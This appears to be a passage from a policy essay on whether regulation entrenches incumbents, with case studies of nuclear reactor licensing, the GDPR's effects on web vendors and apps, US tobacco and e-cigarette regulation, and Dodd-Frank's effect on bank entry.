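Developers of new kinds of reactor have complained about the fixed cost of approval. NuScale, the first company to win NRC certification for a small modular reactor (one small enough to build largely in a factory), said it had spent more than $500 million preparing the application. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour for its review. But certification did not secure NuScale a market. Its first planned plant was cancelled in November 2023, after the expected price of power rose and too few utilities signed up.

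Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The Act cuts hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors by more than half. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power. The fee cut favours newcomers, since fees are a greater burden for a start-up with no sales than for General Electric.

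President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order that gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The order also required the agency to revise its regulations, reconsider its radiation limits, and reorganise in consultation with the White House's cost-cutting team.

In November 2026 the NRC approved construction of four small gas-cooled reactors, designed by the start-up X-energy, at a Dow chemical works in Texas. The NRC (2026) counted it as the third permit for an advanced reactor that year. *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the review took 18 months and that X-energy's chief executive partly credited reforms Congress had ordered over the previous six years. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had received a permit after 14 months, the NRC (2026) reported. Its reactor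 comes from General Electric's nuclear business, so the faster process has also helped an incumbent.

These permits have not yet created competition. X-energy's reactors still need an operating licence, and Dow has not decided whether to build them. Start-ups could also win permits before the executive order. Kairos Power received them for test reactors in 2023 and 2024.

The reforms have renewed the old worry that the regulator will be too eager to approve. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the order would weaken independent oversight. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former NRC chairman, without giving a cause. A commissioner who can be fired at any time has a reason to avoid unpopular refusals, even if nobody asks for a particular decision.

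Start-ups have also sought weaker rules. In December 2024, Last Energy joined Texas and Utah in a lawsuit arguing that some small reactors should not need an NRC licence. If start-ups obtained rules that left the public less safe, that would be corrosive capture by entrants, and it could make the market less concentrated. Whether the recent changes fit that description depends on whether the old limits were stricter than safety required, and Nordhaus and Lyman disagree about that.

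On the same day as the NRC order, Trump told the Department of Energy to set up a programme to approve test reactors without an NRC licence. The department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so for these reactors one agency again handles both promotion and approval, which Congress separated in 1974.

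## Europe's data protection law and the web industry

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can start collecting people's data without asking a regulator, and risks a fine later if it breaks the rules. Drug and nuclear regulators, by contrast, review a product before anyone can sell or build it. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms. People who argue that AI rules will entrench large companies cite it more than any other digital case, and often say that it raised concentration among web companies by 17 per cent, which is the correct figure for one week after enforcement began.

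### What the law requires

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. It applies to firms in the EU and to firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The personal data it covers includes names, addresses and the identifiers in cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. A firm needs a legal basis for using such data, and regulators consider consent the most appropriate basis for online tracking. The firm must keep records of what it does with the data, protect it, report breaches, and correct or delete a person's data on request. Some firms must also write risk assessments and appoint a data protection officer.

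Part of the cost of compliance grows with the business, because a company with more users gets more requests to delete data. But legal advice, a privacy policy and a record-keeping system cost much the same for ten thousand users as for ten million. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones. Facebook reportedly hired some 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers to comply, according to VoxEU. On the survey figures, a large company pays up to about 41 times as much as a small one, so compliance takes a smaller share of its revenue if that revenue is more than 41 times as large.

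The GDPR's maximum fine is larger relative to revenue for small firms. It is 4 per cent of annual worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Every company with revenue below €500 million therefore faces the same €20 million maximum, which is four years' revenue for a company that takes in €5 million a year.

### Websites and their suppliers

A news website usually relies on other companies to sell its advertising, count its visitors, host its videos and supply its sharing buttons. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each of these vendors, so an outsider can see which ones the site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used these connections to study how websites responded to the GDPR. They sampled more than 27,000 sites, taking the most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Their software opened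 each homepage 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, as if the visitor were in France.

The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a drop of about 15 per cent. Three-quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the HHI for all vendors together rose from 146 to 171, the 17 per cent increase that critics quote.

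Both numbers are far below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market because this calculation treats advertising exchanges, video hosts and font suppliers as one market. It also measures a vendor's share by the number of websites that use it, not by revenue. The four largest categories differ considerably from the total and from each other.

| Type of vendor | HHI before | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
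|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google gained the most. Its share of all links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent in the first week, and Facebook's rose from 3.4 to 3.6 per cent. Without these two companies, the HHI would have fallen by 6 per cent. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9 per cent kept Google. Google and Facebook also lost customers. Facebook, for example, was on 49.8 per cent of the sites before the deadline and 45.0 per cent a week later. Their shares rose because the total number of links fell proportionally more than their own.

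By the end of 2018 the average site had as many vendors as before the law, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. The final version of the study, published in 2023 as *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports this recovery in its abstract and adds that the increase in concentration persisted in advertising, the category regulators had scrutinised most. Advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before the law. An earlier draft, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), may partly explain how critics quote the study. Its abstract gave the first-week figures without the recovery, although the text called the drop in vendors "short-lived".

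The law may still have been reducing vendor use even after the recovery. Vendor use had grown by 6 per cent in the year before the deadline, and at that rate the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December without the GDPR. By then, websites had restored only a third of the vendor links they cut in the first week, and most of the recovery came from vendors they had not used before. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of websites for comparison, because sites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors, so they trust their first-week estimates more than the later ones.

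Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have concluded that they could safely add vendors again. Johnson and colleagues studied two later moments when enforcement seemed more likely: the advertising industry's adoption of stricter consent standards in autumn 2020, and a French compliance deadline in spring 2021. Both times, websites cut vendors and concentration rose. So the 2018 increase in concentration was probably not due to chance, and the GDPR might have had a more lasting effect if regulators had enforced it.

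### A third of the apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reached a much more alarming conclusion in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to under 2 million a year later. After the law took effect, 47 per cent fewer new apps entered the store each quarter than before.

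The apps that left, a third of the total, together accounted for an average of only 3.3 per cent of usage, so their exit did little to concentrate the market. If their users moved to the remaining apps in proportion to existing shares, each remaining app's share would rise by a factor of 1/0.967 and the HHI by about 7 per cent.

Janßen and colleagues attribute most of the harm to apps that developers never launched. The groups of apps launched after the GDPR were 47 per cent smaller and had 45 per cent less usage relative to the number of Android users. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent. The missing apps would therefore have been nearly as popular, on average, as the ones that appeared. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a more expensive launch would have discouraged only the bad ones.

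To turn this into a loss for consumers, Janßen and colleagues estimated how readily people substitute one app for another. They express this as a number σ, which is 1 if apps are perfect substitutes. If all apps were equally good, the benefit that consumers get from N apps in their model would be roughly proportional to

N^(1 − σ).

They estimated σ at 0.36. Removing 47 per cent of the apps leaves 0.53 of them, and 0.53 to the power of 1 − σ, or 0.64, is about 0.67, a loss of a third. Their full calculation gives a long-run loss of 32 per cent, which applies once all the apps on offer come from the smaller post-GDPR groups.

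The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a σ of 0.75, the loss is about 13 per cent. If developers can predict success even slightly, as the smaller fall in popular apps suggests, the loss is 17.5 per cent. The result also assumes that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps. If the law caused only half of that fall, the simple formula gives a loss of 16 per cent. None of these figures includes the value of better privacy. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, partly because it was already falling.

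Google was also removing outdated apps from its store at the time. In a reply to the study, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android. It then began its first large-scale removals in the store's ten years. On 29 March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared, and about half a million more had gone by the end of April. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store fell by only 3 or 4 per cent around the GDPR deadline.

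Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and thought their timing did not fit, but they missed this clear-out, which fits some of their own evidence well. In the year after the GDPR, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 per cent of apps from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, depending on the country. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law reached far beyond Europe, but Google removing old apps everywhere would produce the same pattern. They also found that apps asking for sensitive data left almost twice as often as others, but Google was also acting against apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

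The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because Apple's store also received about half as many new apps by late 2018 as in mid-2017. On both platforms the decline started well before the deadline. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or something else may have been discouraging them. An October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers measured the law's effect more directly. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey could not include developers who had left the business, so the true numbers may be higher. The GDPR very likely kept some apps off the market, but nobody has shown that it removed a third of them.

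### Costs, profits and investment

Demirer and colleagues compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. They used a large cloud-computing company's records from 2015 to 2021, which showed how much data its customers stored and how much computing they did. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data than the American ones and did 15 per cent less computing.

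They estimated from these changes that the law raised the cost of data by 22 per cent on average, and by less for larger firms. Firms need data and computing together and cannot easily replace one with the other, so a large cut in storage implies that data became much more expensive. But data makes up only about 23 per cent of what firms spend on data and computing, and that spending is a small part of their total costs. Production costs therefore rose by 0.6 per cent for software companies, 0.2 per cent for other services and 0.1 per cent for manufacturers.

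These figures make the GDPR look milder than it was because they cover only variable costs. They leave out the fixed costs of lawyers and compliance systems, which matter most for the number of firms in a market. The comparison also excludes multinationals, so it cannot show how Google or Facebook fared against small European firms.

Fixed costs should reduce profits. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared companies by how much they depended on European customers. The law reduced technology companies' profits by 2.1 per cent, but their sales did not fall, which suggests that the companies faced higher costs rather than lost customers.

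Critics quote figures from earlier estimates. In *The GDPR effect*, Frey and Presidente put the average fall in profits at 8 per cent across all the companies they studied. Tech Monitor reported their breakdown for information technology, where large firms' profits fell by 4.6 per cent and small firms' by about 12 per cent. Small firms are more likely than large ones to have suffered, since every theory of fixed costs predicts it. But the published estimate for technology companies is lower than the early estimate for either group, so the gap between large and small firms may also be smaller than the early figures suggest.

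The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture funding for European technology start-ups fell relative to funding for American ones after the GDPR. Johnson (2024) reports that the fall was larger for ventures that relied on data, as one would expect if the law was the cause. The size of the effect also varied with how strict businesses considered their national regulator. Less funding in the first year or so could plausibly lead to fewer competitors later, but it is not certain to.

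Other research found small or even favourable effects. In *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), an earlier version of the review, Johnson writes that economists have "largely—though not universally" found harm to firms. Ran Zhuo and colleagues, for example, found no short-term effect on the agreements by which internet networks connect to each other. That is reassuring about the internet's basic infrastructure, but it does not contradict the findings about website vendors, which account for little internet traffic. Vincent Lefrere and colleagues found that online publishers used fewer vendors but did not produce less content. In a study of online travel companies, Guy Aridor and colleagues found that advertisers valued the remaining trackable users more highly, which partly made up for the loss of users who had opted out.

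### Why the large vendors gained

Compliance costs, the usual explanation for large firms' gains, fit the app developers' answers and would explain why investors became cautious, but they explain little of what happened to website vendors in 2018. If costs had driven small vendors out of business, many should have disappeared from the data. But vendors that left accounted for only 2 per cent of the original links with websites, and new vendors added about as many. Most of the small vendors that lost business were still operating after their customers dropped them.

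A website is itself liable if it shares data unlawfully, so it has a reason to choose vendors that seem legally safe. The law made this choice harder by requiring "appropriate" security measures without saying exactly which ones. A website cannot easily check whether an obscure advertising company complies, but it may assume that Google has enough lawyers to comply and that a regulator would pursue Google first. Johnson and colleagues cannot tell how much of Google's gain came from this perceived safety and how much from a better product. They found that websites kept Google and Facebook even though both were harder to use because neither had joined the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent.

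Websites' own decisions explain the rise in concentration better than their visitors' consent choices do. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, rose by about 25 points both on sites that used consent tools and on sites that did not. Economists had expected visitors' choices to cause the rise, because people might more readily consent to share data with companies they knew.

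An exemption for small vendors would do little to change this preference and could strengthen it, because a website owner worried about liability may be less willing to hire a vendor that does not have to keep full records. In the earlier example of a hospital choosing a diagnostic system, a trusted test helped the unknown supplier more than the famous one. Certification under the GDPR could help small vendors in the same way, if they could afford it. Amazon, which has an obvious interest in lighter rules, has asked the EU to make certification simpler and cheaper for small companies.

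Enforcement affects competition too. In their 2020 draft, Johnson and colleagues modelled a website that earns revenue R from advertising and thinks there is a probability α that a regulator will fine it. Its expected profit is

(1 − 0.04α)R − payments to vendors.

As α, the expected chance of a fine, rises, each vendor is worth less to the website. The website drops the vendors with the highest costs first, so concentration rises. But even if a fine were certain, it would reduce a vendor's value by only 4 per cent, which seems too little to explain why sites dropped a quarter of their advertising vendors. Some of the dropped vendors may have been earning the sites almost nothing. The model also leaves out the law's alternative maximum fine of €20 million, which would be a far greater threat to a small website.

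EU fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks as large a fine as a site with the same revenue and many European visitors, but has less European business to protect. As a result, sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all European.

National regulators enforce the GDPR, and in a survey 21 of 30 said that they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. The regulator where a company has its main European office usually leads cross-border cases. For Google and Facebook that is Ireland, and critics have worried that these companies would escape enforcement while smaller competitors bore the cost of complying. That would give large firms an advantage separate from the cost of compliance. They have not escaped altogether, since France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million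 over cookies in December 2020, and fined Google again, along with Facebook, in January 2022. It also fined the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000.

Neither form of capture explains these results well. Large American technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, so they were not seeking a barrier against competitors, even if the law later worked as one. Slow enforcement could be a sign of corrosive capture, but only if the industry had helped to cause it, and regulators with too few staff would have been slow anyway.

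### Proposals to ease the law

The GDPR does little to spare small firms. Companies with fewer than 250 employees do not have to keep full records of their data processing, but they lose this exemption if they process data more than occasionally, as almost any online business does. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend the exemption to organisations with fewer than 750 employees, which would have to keep records only where the processing was likely to create a high risk.

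In November 2025 the Commission proposed broader changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have to tell regulators only about data breaches that put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI systems on such data. Both proposals needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

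The record-keeping proposal would lower a fixed cost for smaller firms, though this is only one of their costs. Most of the Digital Omnibus would apply to companies of every size. Easing a law can also favour large firms, because the companies that hold the most personal data might gain the most from being able to train AI on it.

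## Tobacco and e-cigarettes: a market leader that asked to be regulated

Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, spent most of a decade lobbying for the FDA to regulate tobacco, whereas large technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, over the opposition of the company's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard. President Obama described the law as a victory over the tobacco companies when he signed it, but a spokesman for Altria, the parent of Philip Morris, told The Washington Times (2009) that it was important to remember "we supported this".

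### What Philip Morris hoped to gain

In 1996 the FDA claimed that it could already regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. Philip Morris and other companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris then began to publicise its support for a new law.

Lawsuits had forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents, so Philip Morris's reasons for seeking regulation are unusually well recorded. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, analysed about 3,000 of these documents, most from 2000 and 2001. They concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its poor reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. In a poll it commissioned in March 2001, half of adults had an unfavourable view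 of the company. That share fell to 35 per cent once respondents learned that it supported FDA regulation.

Executives also wanted predictable rules and protection from lawsuits. They thought regulation was inevitable and expected a milder law from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. The company's lawyers drafted model bills. When a senator's staff planned to repeal a clause that blocked some lawsuits against the industry, the company's chief lobbyist promised to do "everything in our power to kill this bill". Philip Morris concealed its support for two bills so that it would not seem to be dictating to Congress. One of its lawyers told a congressman that opposition from other tobacco companies was useful because it made the effort look less "pro-tobacco".

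McDaniel and Malone report no document showing that Philip Morris supported the law to protect its market share. Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, lists keeping out new competitors among the benefits of regulation to the company, but infers this from Stigler's theory. The lack of a document is only weak evidence that the company didn't have this motive, because few of the company papers date from after 2001 and a company facing lawsuits has reason not to write such things down. Still, the motives on record are enough to explain its support.

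The final law gave Philip Morris only part of what it had wanted.

| Philip Morris's position in 2000–01 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|
| The FDA may not remove all nicotine | The same limit |
| The FDA may not make cigarettes unappealing to smokers | No such limit |
| Text-only warnings on 25% of the pack | Large picture warnings on front and back |
| Companies may keep terms such as "light" | A ban on such terms |
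| A reduced-risk product must benefit individual smokers | It must also benefit the health of the whole population |

The law also banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate from cigarettes, but not menthol, even though menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of sales by value. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) reports that many people saw this exemption as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. Yet the best-selling menthol brand, Newport, belonged to Lorillard, which opposed the bill. The exemption protected the whole industry's sales and gave Philip Morris no particular advantage over its rivals, so it is better evidence of corrosive capture than of capture that bars entry.

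### How the law could protect the leader

Reynolds and Lorillard feared that limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead. Smokers who see few advertisements are more likely to buy a brand they already know, and in 2008 Marlboro outsold all of Reynolds's and Lorillard's brands combined, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. The law ended tobacco brands' remaining sponsorship of sports and entertainment. It also limited advertisements in publications with many young readers to black text on a white background.

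Reynolds and several other companies challenged the advertising rules in court, but Philip Morris did not join them, as Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reported. In 2012 an appeals court struck down the ban on colour and pictures, so the limit that might have done the most harm to lesser-known brands never took effect.

Barker points out that less advertising would probably also shrink the whole cigarette market. If a leader's share rose from 50 to 52 per cent while total sales fell by 5 per cent, its own sales would fall from 50 to 49.4 per cent of the original market. Its profits might still rise if it saved enough on advertising.

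The second protection was a review of new products. To sell one, a company had to show the FDA that its sale was appropriate for protecting public health, considering both people who used tobacco and people who did not. Products on sale by 15 February 2007 were exempt. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine a new conventional cigarette passing this test.

A company could avoid the full review if its product was a minor modification of an existing one or "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market. For the first 21 months, it could start selling as soon as it submitted a claim of equivalence. A newcomer could therefore bring out a cigarette much like the old ones, but would struggle to win customers with something different. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argued that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris,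 because it would tend to preserve a market that the company already led.

### Cigarette sales after 2009

Philip Morris had 50.4 per cent of the market at the end of 2008. That share alone contributed 50.4², or about 2,540 points, to the HHI, so the market was already far above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. The company's share has since fallen to roughly 45 per cent. Marlboro had 39.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down one percentage point, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026).

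Discount cigarette brands have been taking customers from Marlboro, even though some observers had expected the law to drive out small discount makers, as *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations* reported in 2009. The price gap between Marlboro and discount brands grew from 31 per cent in 2018 to 43 per cent in 2023, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *United States*.

The largest change in the market came from a merger. In 2015 Reynolds, which had about 28 per cent of sales when the law passed, bought Lorillard, which had about 10 per cent. At those shares the merger would have added 2 × 28 × 10 = 560 points to the HHI, but antitrust officials made the companies sell four brands to a competitor, Imperial. Three companies already held more than 90 per cent of the cigarette market in 2004. *Mapping of US tobacco industry* shows that the five largest held 95 per cent in 2022.

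Philip Morris might have lost more customers without the law. *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* (Mirza, 2019) examines this possibility by comparing countries that banned tobacco advertising at different times. A ban raised the HHI by about 600 points, or 13 per cent of the average. Comprehensive bans had a stronger effect, and limited restrictions had little or none. The American restrictions are limited, so they probably did little to protect Philip Morris. Its rivals' fears would have been more justified if the FDA could have banned all tobacco advertising.

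### E-cigarettes and pre-market approval

The 2009 law first covered cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, and let the FDA add other tobacco products later. The agency added e-cigarettes in May 2016. The law exempted products that were on sale in America in February 2007 from review, which covered Marlboro but hardly any e-cigarettes. The FDA let existing e-cigarettes stay on the market for a time, and a court eventually set September 2020 as the deadline for their makers to apply for review. Companies could keep selling old cigarettes without passing this review, even though e-cigarettes are less harmful.

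In practice, an applicant must show that its product helps adults quit or cut down on cigarettes and does not attract teenagers (Perrone 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). In 2016 the FDA estimated that an application would cost about $130,000 on average for a liquid and $470,000 for a device, but manufacturers expected to spend millions. Even on the FDA's figures, a small company with 100 flavours and strengths of liquid would need $13 million if it could not share studies between them, while a large company with one device and three cartridges might need less than $1 million.

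More than 500 companies had applied for over 6.5 million products by the deadline, and later applications raised the total to about 26 million. The FDA rejected nearly all of them, often because required parts were missing. These totals exaggerate the number of competitors the process kept out, because every combination of flavour, strength and bottle size can count as a separate product. One company had applied for about 4.5 million.

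By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products. Large tobacco companies owned 34 of them, under the brands Vuse (Reynolds, now part of British American Tobacco), Logic (Japan Tobacco) and NJOY (Altria). The other five belonged to Juul, in which Altria had held a 35 per cent stake until 2023. NJOY was independent when it won its first authorisations in 2022. Altria bought it the next year for about $2.75 billion, much as large drug companies buy small ones with promising compounds.

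The list is weaker evidence that approval favours large firms than it looks, because flavours explain part of the pattern. Most of the authorised products taste of tobacco, while small companies mainly sold sweet and fruity liquids, which the FDA considered more attractive to children. The agency also ruled against large companies. In 2022 it ordered Juul off the market, a decision it later reversed, and in 2023 it rejected menthol cartridges for Reynolds's best-selling device.

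Small companies also complained that the FDA had changed its requirements. The agency had told applicants that they might not need long-term studies, then refused flavoured liquids for lack of strong evidence that they helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this complaint, finding the refusals consistent enough with the earlier guidance, though it told a lower court to reconsider whether the FDA should have read the companies' marketing plans. But in August 2026 an appeals court overturned refusals that covered more than 1.2 million flavoured products. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the judges found the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a "de facto ban".

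The agency had already become more lenient. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised four e-cigarettes from an independent company, Glas, including the first fruit flavours. In Glas's study, smokers who used mango and blueberry did not switch from cigarettes significantly more often than those who used tobacco flavour. The FDA had required Juul and NJOY to show such an advantage for menthol. It excused Glas because users must unlock each device, which makes it hard for teenagers to use. This reduced the agency's main worry, which was teenage use. A small company therefore passed an easier test than its larger competitors had faced. In August the FDA also authorised Juul's new device, which checks the user's age (CBS News, *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*, 2026). These decisions bring the number of authorised products to more than 40.

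### A barrier that many sellers ignore

Most e-cigarettes sold in America have no authorisation. In early 2026 Altria's chief executive told investors that illicit products made up more than 70 per cent of the market, according to CSP Daily News. Altria wants tougher enforcement against these competitors, so it has a reason to choose a high estimate. Many of the illicit products are flavoured disposables from China, often sold through vape shops that standard sales data don't cover.

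If 70 per cent of sales are illicit, a company with half of all legal sales has only 15 per cent of total sales. Its share adds 2,500 points to an HHI calculated from legal sales but only 225 to one calculated from all sales. Counting only authorised products therefore makes the market look much more concentrated than it is.

Weak enforcement can also reverse the effect that Salop and Scheffman described, because companies that obey the law pay for studies and give up popular flavours, while sellers that ignore it do neither. A small manufacturer that wants to stay legal may suffer most, because it can't afford an application or win back customers from illegal sellers. The public also loses much of the benefit of review, since most of what people buy has not passed it.

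Authorisation has not made the legal sellers secure. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Nicotine Market Shares Flat in December*, Juul's share of tracked e-cigarette sales fell from 74.6 per cent in May 2019 to 24.2 per cent in convenience stores at the end of 2023. Vuse had 42 per cent at that point and NJOY less than 3 per cent. In 2025, Altria had to withdraw its main NJOY device after Juul won a patent case. In its forecast for 2026, Altria assumed that the device would not return and that enforcement against illicit products would have limited effect.

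Enforcement could still turn the approval rule into a real barrier. AlphaSense's *Altria Group Inc Earnings* (2026) reports Altria's estimate that America had about 20 million adult vapers in September 2026, a million fewer than a year earlier, mainly because fewer people were using illicit products. But in May the FDA had issued guidance that made some unauthorised products with pending applications a low priority for enforcement. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the decision surprised senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre. The guidance could help large companies as well as small ones. A letter published by Senator Durbin's office asked Altria whether it was using the guidance to bring new products to market without authorisation.

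### The public health case

Health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Cancer Society knew that Philip Morris might benefit from the 2009 law, but they supported it because tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year and they thought only a compromise could pass. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, had concluded in 2007 that existing measures would reduce smoking somewhat further but that larger, lasting reductions required stronger federal regulation.

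Glantz and colleagues thought the health groups had settled for too little. They objected to the industry's non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific committee. They also objected to requirements that the agency consider technical feasibility and smuggling, because companies could use those requirements in lawsuits to block new rules. They thought the political climate after the 2008 election would have allowed a stronger bill. Some of their pessimism was justified. Lawsuits delayed the picture warnings for years. The FDA did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

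The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21 per cent in 2009 to about 10 per cent in 2024. The law did not cause all of this fall, because smoking had been declining for decades, the federal cigarette tax rose sharply in 2009, and some smokers switched to e-cigarettes. But preventing even 1 per cent of the deaths that tobacco was causing would have saved about 4,000 lives a year.

Less competition between cigarette makers may not harm the public, because competition tends to lower prices and people smoke more when cigarettes are cheaper. If the law had strengthened Philip Morris's position and let it charge more, smokers would have paid more, but some would have quit. The stronger objection is that the law makes it harder to sell less harmful substitutes than to keep selling existing cigarettes. Congress could correct this without giving up the FDA's authority over tobacco,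 for instance by making the test for e-cigarettes easier or ending the exemption for cigarettes. Any capture was therefore probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

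## Banks and credit-rating agencies: heavy rules and licensed assessors

Unlike Philip Morris, most of America's largest banks fought their new law, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Critics say that it protected them anyway, because smaller banks could not afford to comply. The Act also tried to reform the credit-rating agencies, private companies that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Their history bears on the separate question of who chooses and pays a private assessor when the law relies on its judgement.

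### The claim that Dodd-Frank destroyed small banks

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the case against the Act in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*. By 2018 compliance had taken more than $38.9 billion and 82.9 million hours of paperwork. Between 2012 and 2019 the number of community banks, which are mostly small and local, fell by 30 per cent, from 6,802 to 4,750. R Street concludes that a law meant to constrain the largest banks sped up the elimination of their smaller competitors.

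The bank numbers, which come from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), are correct, but the FDIC's *Structural Change Among Community and Noncommunity Banks* (2020) gives little support to R Street's conclusion. Just under 30 per cent of community banks closed in those years, compared with 36 per cent of larger banks. Other community banks bought about two-thirds of the community banks that closed. Larger banks did gain, because they tended to buy the bigger community banks and so took over more than half of the branches.

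The number of banks had been falling since 1986. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, trace the fall to the loosening of legal limits on bank branches. For most of American history banks could not open branches in other states, and some states banned branches altogether. These laws protected local banks from distant competitors, and between 1960 and 1980 the country had 12,000 to 13,000 independent banks. States began to relax the laws in the 1970s, and Congress removed most of the remaining limits in 1994. By 2000, ten years before Dodd-Frank, the country had fewer than 7,000 independent banks.

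Banks did not disappear faster after Dodd-Frank either. According to the FDIC, voluntary mergers removed 3.9 per cent of banks a year between 1985 and 2011, and the same share between 2012 and 2019. Failures became rarer. The big change was in new banks, which added 1.4 per cent a year to the total in the earlier period and only 0.1 per cent in the later one. If the Act reduced competition, it probably did so mainly by discouraging people from starting banks.

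### Why so few people started banks

Americans started more than 130 banks a year on average between 1976 and 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that the lack of new banks accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in bank numbers between 2007 and 2013. With normal entry, the country would have lost 269 banks instead of 836.

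Regulation was an obvious possible cause, but interest rates had also fallen almost to zero. Banks earn much of their income from the gap between the interest they charge borrowers and the interest they pay depositors, and very low rates narrow that gap. New banks are affected most because they have no older loans at higher rates. Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate the two causes. They estimated how the chance of a new bank opening in a county depended on interest rates and on local conditions such as population and income, and they added a variable for the period from 2010 onward to capture whatever else had changed.

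The model predicts 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. With 2013 interest rates and local economies but without the 2010 switch, it predicts 34, so at least 75 per cent of the fall would have happened without any new regulation. With the 2006 economy and the switch on, it predicts 9, a fall of 94 per cent.

These percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause could deter the same founder. If weak economic conditions deter three-quarters of would-be founders and the 2010 change deters 94 per cent of the rest, about two new banks a year remain. But the 2010 change includes fear of risk and any special effects of near-zero interest rates, as well as Dodd-Frank. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), an earlier version with the full calculations, Adams and Gramlich say that regulation alone could account for anywhere from none to 93 per cent of the fall.

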